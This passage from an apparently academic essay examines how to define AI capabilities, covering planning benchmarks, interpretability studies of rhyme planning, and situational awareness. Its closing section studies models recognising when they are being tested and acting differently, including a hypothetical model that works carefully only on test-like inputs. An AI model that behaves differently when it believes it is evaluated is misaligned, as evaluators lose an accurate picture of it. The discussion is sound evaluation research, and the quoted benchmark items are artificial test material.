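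Different realisers can fill the same role in different kinds of system. Lewis suggests that pain, for example, might be one neural state in one species and a different state in another. Similarly, one AI system might solve the mazes with a search program that a person wrote, and another with a method it learned in training. We would then have to apply the toy theory to each system separately, and P would refer to a different state in each, although both states would fill the same role.

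If two states fill the role of P in one system, Lewis would conclude that the theory is false and that P refers to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. Suppose a system finds routes by listing the possible moves and then marking the shortest path, never does one without the other, and fails if either step is missing. Each step then fits the description of P, and so does the whole process. Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope for theories that only one set of things satisfies. Adding laws to a theory reduces the risk that several states will fit it, but increases the risk that none will.

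The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed a more lenient rule, under which P and M name some pair that satisfies the theory if any pair does. In symbols: ∃x ∃y T(x, y; O) → T(P, M; O). Lewis objects that the rule does not specify which pair they name. He suggests testing the two proposals by asking whether people would call a theory false on learning that it had several realisers. For capabilities, the answer seems to favour Carnap. Few evaluators would stop saying that a system can plan on finding that two of its states fit the description.

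### Adding a fifth task

Suppose researchers add a fifth task, in which the system must schedule seven meetings so that nobody has to be in two places at once. They also add a law that having P causes success on this task and that systems without P fail it. The definition of P now mentions five tasks, so the meaning of "planning" may have changed.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case. An investigator starts with seven tests that seem related to intelligence. Scores on four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate, so the investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, turns out to correlate with those four, and the investigator has to revise that conclusion. Cronbach and Meehl treat this as learning more about intelligence, whereas an operationalist would have to say that the investigator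 had adopted a new concept.

Lewis considers two answers without choosing between them. The first is that terms always take their meaning from the latest version of the theory. Their meanings then change all the time without anyone noticing, and two scientists who disagree slightly about a physical constant mean different things by the same words. The second is that terms keep the meaning they had when they were first introduced. This works only if a term can still refer to something when the original theory was slightly wrong, so Lewis lets it refer to the nearest realiser, provided there is just one and it is near enough. If the detective gets one time wrong, the story is strictly true of nobody, but X still refers to Plum.

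The choice makes no difference in the simplest case, where exactly one pair of states satisfies the original four laws. Any pair that satisfies all five laws also satisfies the original four, so it must be the same pair. Adding a law can therefore make the theory false, but it cannot change what P refers to.

Near-realisers complicate defining a capability by its role. Suppose that what we called planning is really two separate abilities, finding routes and putting things in order.

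| Task | What actually causes success |
|---|---|
| Open maze | Route-finding |
| Word list | Memory |
| Hidden maze | Route-finding and memory |
| Errands | Ordering |
| Timetable | Ordering |

With the first four tasks, three of the four laws are true if P is route-finding and only two are true if P is ordering, so route-finding is the nearest realiser. When the timetable task is included, three of the five laws are true either way, so neither realiser is nearer and P refers to nothing. A sixth task that depended on ordering would make ordering the nearest realiser.

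This example counts every law equally, which Lewis does not require. He says that near-realisation is easy to understand but hard to analyse. His reply works well when a theory contains small mistakes, but much less well when one supposed capability turns out to be two. If the latest theory fixes the meaning, researchers could change what "planning" refers to just by adding more tasks of one kind. If the original theory fixes it, "planning" still refers to route-finding, but only because the first test suite happened to contain two mazes. Reporting the two abilities separately would be more informative.

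### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that physics tells us only about the structure of the unobserved world. Newman pointed out that, given enough objects, one can always group them so that they have any structure one likes. To know only that some such structure exists is therefore to know little more than how many objects there are. Later philosophers turned this into an objection to Ramsey sentences. Applied to the toy theory, it goes as follows:

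1. Anyone who asserts the Ramsey sentence claims only that some x and y fit the pattern in T.
2. Any collection of systems, however arbitrary, can serve as x or y.
3. If the test results follow the predicted pattern, collections that fit it always exist.
4. Therefore, asserting the Ramsey sentence adds nothing to the claim that the results follow the pattern.

Suppose we test ten systems. Three succeed on all four tasks, two solve only the open maze and the errands, four succeed only on the word list, and one fails everything. Let x be the collection of five systems that solved the open maze, and y the collection of seven that repeated the words. The three systems in both collections are the same three that solved the hidden maze, as the theory predicts. We have found an x and a y without learning anything about the systems' internals.

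The usual reply rejects the second premise. In the toy theory, x has to *cause* success, and belonging to the collection of systems that solved the open maze does not cause a system to solve it. Lewis made a similar point in reply to John Winnie, who had proved that a theory can always be satisfied in several ways. In Winnie's proof, a phrase such as "is bigger than" can change its meaning when it applies to unobserved things. Lewis insists that such phrases keep their ordinary meaning, which rules out most of Winnie's alternatives. Keeping the meaning of "causes" fixed has the same effect in the toy theory.

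This answers the objection, but the definition is no longer purely structural, because it relies on our already understanding causation. Hilary Putnam later argued that statements about causes are just more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others and that our words refer to the natural ones where possible. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply succeeds.

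The objection has a counterpart in statistics. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The data fitted a standard statistical model of ability perfectly, although no ability produced them. A good fit between scores and a theory of capabilities is therefore weak evidence that the capabilities exist. Changing the supposed cause and checking whether the scores change as the theory predicts would give better evidence.

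### Block's lookup table

Newman's objection concerns claims that are too easy to satisfy. The philosopher Ned Block raised a different problem, which is that a system might behave in exactly the right way and still lack the capability. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues roughly as follows:

1. A large team of clever people could, in principle, store a sensible reply to everything that anyone might say in a conversation of limited length.
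2. A machine that looked up these replies would behave just as an intelligent person would, both in the conversations it had and in any others it might have had.
3. The machine would not be intelligent, because it would only be retrieving what the team had stored.
4. Therefore, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that the machine would not be intelligent. They suggest treating the idea that language models are such machines as a null hypothesis, and they think the evidence refutes it. Language models can repeat long passages from their training data, but they can also combine patterns in new ways.

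One response to Block is that no such machine could exist. Even a table for mazes soon becomes impossibly large. A five-by-five grid has 40 places where a wall might stand, which gives about 1.1 trillion layouts. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 such places and more than 10⁵⁴ layouts, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. If a real system reliably solves new mazes of this size, it is not using a complete table. That is a good reason not to worry about complete tables in practice, but it does not answer Block's objection to a behavioural *definition* of intelligence, because a definition should also give the right answer in imaginary cases.

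Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent but denies that its inner processes are the reason. On his view, it is not intelligent because it says only what its programmers told it to say, which is a fact about its linguistic behaviour. He compares it to a suitor repeating romantic lines that someone else is whispering to him. The reply is persuasive if "behaviour" includes where the words came from. But Block was discussing a narrower notion, which covers only what a system does, or would do, in response to each input, and a machine and a person could be identical in that respect.

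Some role definitions survive Block's argument, because a role can include relations between inner states. A system might have one table for open mazes and another for hidden ones. If we delete the first table, it can still solve hidden mazes but not open ones. In the toy theory, a system that loses P should fail at both, so having the first table is not planning. A designer could still make both tasks depend on the same table, and excluding such a system would require more laws about how a system produces its routes.

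How much this matters depends on the capability. A system that used a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would give the right answer every time, which would be enough for someone who only needed those answers. But to predict how the system would do on three-digit sums, you would need to know that it was using a table.

### Three sources for the role

We still have to decide which laws belong in the definition. Lewis takes them from common sense. For mental states, he would collect platitudes about how these states relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. Everyone must know these platitudes and know that everyone else knows them. He requires only that most of them be true, since a few may be wrong. For planning, the platitudes might include that people make plans to get what they want, usually follow them, and revise them when circumstances change.

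A definition can also refer only to behaviour. In a later essay, Block describes Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. He also points out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already refer to the mind. The same movements might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what caused them, so a purely behavioural definition would have to avoid words like "throw".

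Definitions can also draw on an empirical theory of the processes inside a system. Such definitions exclude Block's machine most easily, but they may also exclude systems that have the capability. If the theory describes how human brains plan, a system that plans in another way will not qualify, however well it plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a case on which these approaches could disagree. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, AI agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combined a language model with a written record of its experiences and goals, and planned each day. One agent, whose goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on belief and desire, and argue that such agents have both according to theories based only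 on how an agent is disposed to act, and according to most theories that also require internal representations.

The same reasoning applies to planning. On a behavioural definition, organising the party is good evidence of planning. The agent's written plans also seem to fill the common-sense role of a plan, because they depend on its goals, guide its actions and change when something unexpected happens. A definition based on human brain processes would require other evidence, since a text file might fill that role in a very different way from a brain.

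Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, show why behaviour is poor evidence about processes. They examined Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. On one well-known decision task, however, other language models that had only received information about the task came close to Centaur's accuracy. Da Pelo and colleagues call the inference from human-level results to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". A model may still have a capability if its mechanism is not human-like, just as, they note, aeroplanes fly by a different mechanism from birds.

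A behavioural definition is enough to predict what a system will do on tasks like those in the test. Predicting what it will do on very different tasks requires some theory of how it gets its results. That theory can be fairly abstract, such as that the system compares possible actions before choosing one, and it doesn't have to describe the human brain.

### Whether latent capabilities are real

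Lewis was a realist about the things that theories name, holding that they exist if the theory is true. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, explains the popularity of realism among psychometricians as a reaction to operationalism. Borsboom and colleagues, who are among these realists, contrast their view with *constructivism*, which treats latent variables as products of the human mind, and *instrumentalism*, which treats them as useful tools for summarising or predicting scores.

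Borsboom and colleagues' main argument is about error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Under the statistical models that psychologists use, Jane could still be more intelligent, and the models can even give the probability of such a mistake. But they argue that the scores can rank the two wrongly only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent.

They also point to the direction of explanation. Psychologists assume that dominant people answer a questionnaire differently *because* they are dominant. Socioeconomic status works the other way round. It is just a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves it. An average score on several planning benchmarks is a summary like socioeconomic status, whereas a planning capability that explains the scores is like dominance, and only the capability needs a realist interpretation.

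The argument from error shows what researchers assume when they use these models, but not that the assumption is true. An instrumentalist can also reply that John's "true" level is just the average score he would get on a much longer test of the same kind. An estimate of his level could then be wrong even if there is no hidden attribute.

For AI benchmarks, this reply is often good enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) explains that a benchmark score is a sound estimate of a model's average performance on new items if the test items are independent of the model, randomly sampled from the relevant kind of item, and numerous enough. None of these conditions involves a latent capability. But conclusions about other kinds of task, or about planning in general, need further assumptions, and a real capability underlying the scores is one way to justify them.

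Even if a latent variable is real, scores may not reveal its form. Borsboom and colleagues note that the correlations that led psychologists to posit five personality traits, each a matter of degree, would fit six distinct types of people equally well. They also argue that a latent variable may explain why people differ without explaining what happens inside any one person. Suppose people at a given level of intelligence have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. Each of them might succeed on 70% of attempts, or 70% of them might always succeed while the rest always fail. Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable cannot be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015) responds in *What is causal about individual differences?* that the objection shows what strong assumptions these models need.

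Evaluators cannot tell the two cases apart by testing people, who would have to forget the question after each attempt. With most language models, they can ask the same question a hundred times in separate conversations. The results would show whether the 70% describes each model or only the group, but not what inside a model causes it to succeed.

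## Planning: which task results the concept requires

The toy theory in the previous section defined planning by success at mazes, errands and a timetable, without explaining what these tasks have in common. A fuller definition would describe what a system does when it plans. Planning in the ordinary sense seems to involve at least five things. Each can be tested with a task, but a system could also pass that task without planning.

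| A system that can plan … | Task that tests this | A way to pass without planning |
|---|---|---|
| finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal | Solve a new problem | Recall the solution to a similar problem |
| respects preconditions, so that every action is possible when its turn comes | Run the plan in a simulator that rejects forbidden steps | Pick any permitted action at each step |
| checks a proposed plan | Decide whether a plan works and, if not, where it fails | Guess from the plan's length, if faulty plans tend to be shorter |
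| revises the plan when the world changes | Continue from an unexpected new situation | Undo the change and carry on with the old plan |
| chooses an early step because of a later one | Solve a problem in which the most tempting first step is a mistake | Follow a fixed recipe that avoids the mistake |

Blocksworld, a standard test problem in AI, illustrates the last clause. A hand moves coloured blocks one at a time, and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red, a blue and a green block stand side by side, and the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on green. Putting red on blue immediately achieves half of the goal, but the hand must then take red off before it can move blue. A system that looks ahead will put blue on green first.

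A system could also solve a Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. This recipe solves every Blocksworld problem, so the system's successes would not be luck. But the system can follow the recipe without working out what any step will lead to, and the recipe would not help it plan parcel deliveries.

Some published definitions require less. *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu et al., 2024) counts an agent as making a sequential plan if each decision takes it from one subgoal to the next and it finally reaches its goal. Under this definition, someone who walks to work by habit would be making a sequential plan.

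The five clauses also take the list of possible actions as given, so they don't cover the ability to identify those actions. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguish identifying the available actions from putting them in an order that works. They argue that language models are good at identifying actions because they are trained on so much text about what people do. A model's wedding plan can therefore look impressive if nobody checks whether the steps interfere with each other.

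### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that covers most of the clauses. It has eight kinds of task in two settings, Blocksworld and Logistics (a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes). The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt describes the permitted actions in English and includes at least one worked example, and a program checks the answer.

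In one problem, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 took yellow off orange and put it down, took red off blue and put it down, then picked up orange and stacked it on red. This plan is correct under PlanBench's scoring, although moving red was unnecessary. The same answer would be wrong in a separate task that requires the most efficient plan.

An updated version of the paper gives the following Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and an older model, InstructGPT-3.

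| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan | 34% | 7% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 33% | 6% |
| Check a plan and explain any fault | 59% | 12% |
| Predict the result of a series of actions | 32% | 1% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% | 7% |
| Solve the worked example again, with its goals in a different order | 77% | 78% |

The last row shows how much a shortcut can matter. In that row, the problem is the same as the worked example, so a model can solve it by copying the example's plan. InstructGPT-3, which solved almost no new problems, did slightly better than GPT-4 on this task.

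The replanning task has a less obvious shortcut. In Blocksworld, the unexpected change always puts the block in the hand on top of another block. Picking it up again restores the earlier situation, so a model could get every item right by adding that one step before the rest of the old plan, which is in the prompt. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did better at replanning than at planning, though it also had fewer steps left to find. The shortcut is less useful in Logistics, where the change moves a parcel from a vehicle to a random place and the vehicle may have to go and fetch it.

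For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 study gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each. Thirty-nine people found a plan that worked, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

### Renaming the actions

GPT-4 solved a third of the problems, perhaps by planning or perhaps by drawing on what it had read about hands and blocks. To find out which, Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the actions and conditions but kept the rules the same. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking one becomes "feast", and the hand being empty becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular subject. Conventional planning programs use only the stated rules, so renaming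 does not affect them.

Changing the names greatly reduced GPT-4's success. Without a worked example in the prompt, it solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one of the Mystery problems and none of those with random names. With an example, it solved 206, 26 and 12. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning", since a change of names should not affect reasoning. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying supports the same conclusion. The names do not affect the problem, so a system that was trying to solve it should give the same plan in different words.

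One reply is that the new names add a second task, keeping track of strange words, and that a competent planner might fail at that. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* by telling GPT-4 how to translate the Mystery problems back into ordinary ones. If the words had been the only obstacle, its score should have recovered to about a third, but it rose only to 10%. This result is evidence against the reply but doesn't refute it, because translating the problem and then translating the plan back takes some work.

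It is also unclear how big a drop is compatible with being able to plan. The 50 people in the 2023 study saw only ordinary blocks, but some would surely have made more mistakes with "attack" and "harmony", and nobody would have concluded from those mistakes that they could not plan.

A drop of a few points and a collapse to almost zero call for different interpretations, and graded renaming can help distinguish them. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the conditions in Blocksworld problems. The language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no conditions renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed or illegal steps, so the renaming mostly affected its ability to respect preconditions, or perhaps just to write the new names correctly.

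### What newer models can do

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 110 larger problems, with six to twenty blocks and ordinary names, and it solved 24%.

PlanBench's original problems are now easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of which use disguised names. Gemini did as well alone as with the paper's proposed agent system, whereas GPT-5.4 did much worse alone.

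Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, generating 45 new ones in each of eight settings from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The two middle columns show the number of problems solved, out of 360.

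| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

GPT-4.1 repeats the old pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. Gemini solved nearly as many problems without familiar names, so most of its success cannot depend on them, though they still help. It wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its length limit, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of space.

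Gemini 3.1 Pro might instead have recognised the settings despite the renaming. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight from their structure alone, such as the puzzle game Sokoban from its grid and pushing moves, but it never identified the other four. If recognition explained the result, renaming should have reduced the number of problems solved more in the settings it didn't recognise. The number fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the settings it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

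These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for the clauses about finding plans and respecting preconditions. They are less informative about looking ahead because, as Corrêa and colleagues note, in Blocksworld the model often followed the recipe of putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

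A plan can show that its early steps suit the later ones, but not that the system chose them for that reason. To test whether it did, researchers have examined models' internal computations as they write poetry. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time. It could write a rhyming line by waiting until the last word to look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and compose the line to end on it.

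Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To follow the computation, they trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features", which are units of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

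This observation alone would not show that the features affected the output, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, losing the comparison introduced by "like a". They could also make the model end the line with "green", which did not rhyme, by adding a feature for that word taken from another poem. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

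They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written about a peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The words "meadow's verdant" lead up to "green", as they should if the model chooses early steps because of later ones.

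Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed features in the others, or the model may not always plan. They also say that the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they present are ones where it worked.

### Later studies of planning inside models

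Researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which an internal state causes a particular word to appear later, from *backward planning*, in which that state also influences the words leading up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with a simpler method. They measured the average difference in a model's internal state between lines ending in two different rhymes, and added it at the end of a poem's first line. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. All 23 models restored the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests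 that the rest of the line led up to it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) were more sceptical about planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, so there was some forward planning. But the words a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme no more often than those it wrote without steering. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, but their tests differed in ways that may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and compared the results with chance, which can reveal a weak effect. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which by itself indicates the rhyme, and compared two versions of the second line.

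The same models did plan backwards in an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model that Hanna and Ameisen studied closely usually chose "an" correctly. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it do worse, and strengthening such features in smaller models corrected many of their errors. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a". A model can get those items right without planning by using the more common word.

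*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why it matters to intervene on a model's internal state. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models did respond to a change at the last word of the first line, so they got the rhyme directly from that word.

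Yetman's conditions for an internal state to count as representing something help to interpret these results. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, using it must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. In Llama 3.1 70B, the state at the line break carries information about the rhyme but seems to play no causal part in producing it. The model might instead plan its rhymes from the earlier word, so this result does not show that it never plans them.

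### What internal evidence adds to the definition

People who say that someone planned usually mean more than that the early steps turned out to suit the later ones. If the last clause of the definition already contains the word "because", the interventions in the rhyme studies give better evidence than any finished poem could that a model satisfies the definition, but they add nothing to the definition itself. If the clause instead described only behaviour, requiring that a system's early steps suit its later ones, the rhyme studies would add a new clause about what happens inside the system.

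Experiments on behaviour can provide some of the same evidence. In the example with three blocks, an evaluator could change the goal so that blue goes on red and red on green. The best first move is then to put red on green. A model that still moves blue first is not using the goal to choose its first step. A model that changes its first step might be looking ahead or applying the recipe, and evidence from inside the model could help show which. If a model writes out its plan before acting, researchers can also edit the plan and see whether the model's actions change.

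Internal evidence cannot replace the behavioural clauses. A feature for "rabbit" is part of a plan only because of how it affects the line the model writes, so researchers need to know that effect to recognise it as planning. Requiring such features would also exclude Scorpion Maidu, which plans using a search procedure that people wrote. Finding them in a model also does not show that the model can stack blocks.

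### One capability or several

In principle, a system can meet some of the clauses without meeting the others. VAL, the program Valmeekam and colleagues use to check plans, can find the fault in a Blocksworld plan but cannot write a plan. A program that makes random permitted moves satisfies every precondition but rarely reaches a goal.

Some language models also show some of these abilities but not others. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and sent its plans back with a description of the errors from VAL, a plan-checking program. GPT-4 found a correct plan for 41 of them within 15 rounds, so it could often repair a plan once another program had checked it. In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, but when Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 of them to make the goal impossible, it recognised only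 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans that could not work for 54.

If two models rank in opposite orders on two tasks, that is better evidence that the tasks need different capabilities than unequal scores alone, which may only mean that one task is harder. In the renamed problems used by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 in Blocksworld and GPT-5 solved 12. In Miconic, a problem about controlling lifts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 and GPT-5 solved 28. These results could not occur if each model had a single level of planning ability. Both problems test the same clause, finding a plan, so even that clause seems to involve more than one capability.

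Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions involve different parts of a model. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as "piecemeal", since a model may plan ahead when writing "an accountant" but not when writing a couplet. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) also distinguishes discovering a planning strategy from carrying it out. The models in that study planned without writing down their reasoning, and once they had learned a strategy, they could extend it a few steps beyond their training.

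Researchers do not agree on how to divide planning. PlanBench has eight kinds of task, and *ACPBench* (2024) names seven reasoning tasks that efficient planning requires. But the evidence so far favours treating "planning" as a name for a group of related capabilities, so an evaluator who says that a model can plan should say which clause and which kind of problem the claim covers. Newer models may perform more uniformly across clauses than GPT-4 did, but PlanBench's original problems are no longer a good way to test this, because a model that scores 97% on them has little room to do better at one clause than at another.

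## Situational awareness: one term and several sets of tasks

"Situational awareness" has two meanings in AI evaluation. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) traces the older one to Mica Endsley, who in 1988 described it as perceiving the relevant features of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating how they may change. A pilot who notices that fuel is low and works out which airports are still within reach has situational awareness in this sense. AI safety researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, for a model's awareness that it is an AI model and that someone may be testing it.

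### Three definitions

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, count a model as situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

- It knows how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, about as well as a human engineer does.
- It can recognise which of these stages it is in, whenever the stages differ enough for this to be possible.
- Its knowledge is *self-locating*, meaning that it knows these facts apply to itself.

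To explain the third condition, they imagine that the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he *is* Brad Pitt. If the story says that Pitt needs daily medication, he won't go looking for it until he suspects the story is about him.

Berglund and colleagues also offer a formal version, though they do not claim that it is a particularly good one. A model M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether the proposition is true. The third condition then becomes

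M knows that ŷ is the highest-scoring output for input x ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

In words, the definition requires the model to give whichever answer it knows would earn it the best score. This makes self-location testable, but it also builds a propensity into the definition. A model that knew what the graders wanted but gave a different answer out of honesty would count as unaware. Yet if Pitt realised who he was and refused the medication anyway, he would still know who he was.

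Berglund et al. believed that the base models of the time had weak situational awareness at best, so "Taken out of context" tests one component of it. They fine-tuned models on statements such as "Pangolin answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin", then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed after ordinary fine-tuning, but had some success once the training data included hundreds of paraphrases of each description. This shows that a model can act on facts from its training that the prompt does not repeat. The result is not evidence of self-location, because Pangolin is fictional and the model can pass without knowing anything about itself.

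Laine and colleagues (2024), who built the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), use a broader definition. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), their definition requires a model to know what it is and what it can do, recognise its circumstances (such as whether it is being tested or deployed), and act rationally on both. A model could meet this definition without an engineer's knowledge of how developers build models.

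Chen and colleagues, whose loose definition of sequential planning came up in the previous section, define situational awareness through decisions. Roughly, an agent is aware of its situation *s* if

D = D(told *s*)

Here D is what the agent does, and D(told *s*) is what it would do if someone told it that it was in situation *s*. The idea is that a model already knows it is being tested if telling it so doesn't change what it does in the test.

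### A model that reacts to lettered options

Suppose a model works more carefully whenever it sees answer options labelled A, B, C and D, which most tests happen to include. Suppose also that, whatever the format, it works carefully when told it is in a test and quickly when told it is not.

| Input | What the model does | What it would do if told its situation | Aware by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
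| Test with lettered options | Works carefully | Work carefully | Yes |
| Test without them | Works quickly | Work carefully | No |
| Ordinary request with lettered options, such as help with a quiz | Works carefully | Work quickly | No |
| Ordinary request without them | Works quickly | Work quickly | Yes |

Chen and colleagues' definition applies to one setting at a time, so the model counts as aware in the first and last rows. If nearly all tests have lettered options, an evaluator may never see the cases in the other two rows. The model would not count as aware if the definition required the two decisions to match across many settings, including some in which the format is misleading.

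A second problem with the definition is that the equation holds in every row for a model that does arithmetic the same way whatever it is told about its situation. Chen and colleagues' full wording restricts the definition to situations "of which *i* is aware", where *i* is the agent, but this excludes such a model only by assuming what the definition was meant to explain. Their definition of belief suggests a better solution. It applies only to statements to which the agent *responds*, meaning that the agent would decide differently if the statement were false. If the definition of situational awareness had the same requirement, a model that ignores its situation would not count as aware of it.

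Under either repair, a model may still use cues. People also recognise an exam by the rows of desks, but they would not mistake a furniture sale with the same desks for an exam. To meet the repaired definition, a model must be just as flexible in how it uses cues.

Chen and colleagues' test of situational awareness does not match their definition of it. The situational awareness part of their benchmark, CLEAR, consists of 1,000 two-choice questions from SAD. In one question, the model wants more people to cultivate virtue and must choose, given its situation, between being virtuous itself and telling everyone who talks to it about the importance of virtue. The score is the percentage of correct answers. It does not compare what a model does with what it would do if told its situation, so a high score is little evidence that the model meets the definition.

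### The Situational Awareness Dataset

SAD has seven categories of task, which include the following:

- **Facts:** questions about language models, and questions that have different answers for people and for models, such as whether "you" need three meals a day to live.
- **Influence:** questions about what the model can affect, such as whether the current conversation can change how it responds in future.
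- **Self-recognition:** the model sees two continuations of a text, one by a person and one of its own, and must say which is its own.
- **Stages:** the model reads a piece of text and must say whether it would meet such text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment.

Other items require the model to use its knowledge of what it is. In one, the prompt tells AIs to reply in German and gives everyone else a different instruction.

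It is hard to set a human baseline for many of these questions because the right answer is different for a person and a model, as when the question is whether they need to eat. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused several parts of SAD in a larger benchmark and also tested 36 people (high-school students, PhD students and engineers). They left out the questions about human needs and influence, which do not transfer to people, but kept 20 of the stages questions. The median of their 18 models beat the human groups on these questions but on no other ability in the study. This is not very surprising, since most people have never seen the text that developers use to train a model.

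Laine and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to describe its situation, inferred that it was part of a research study testing AI self-awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that the prompt did not include this information. The inference was correct, but asking a model about its own situation strongly hints that its self-awareness is being tested.

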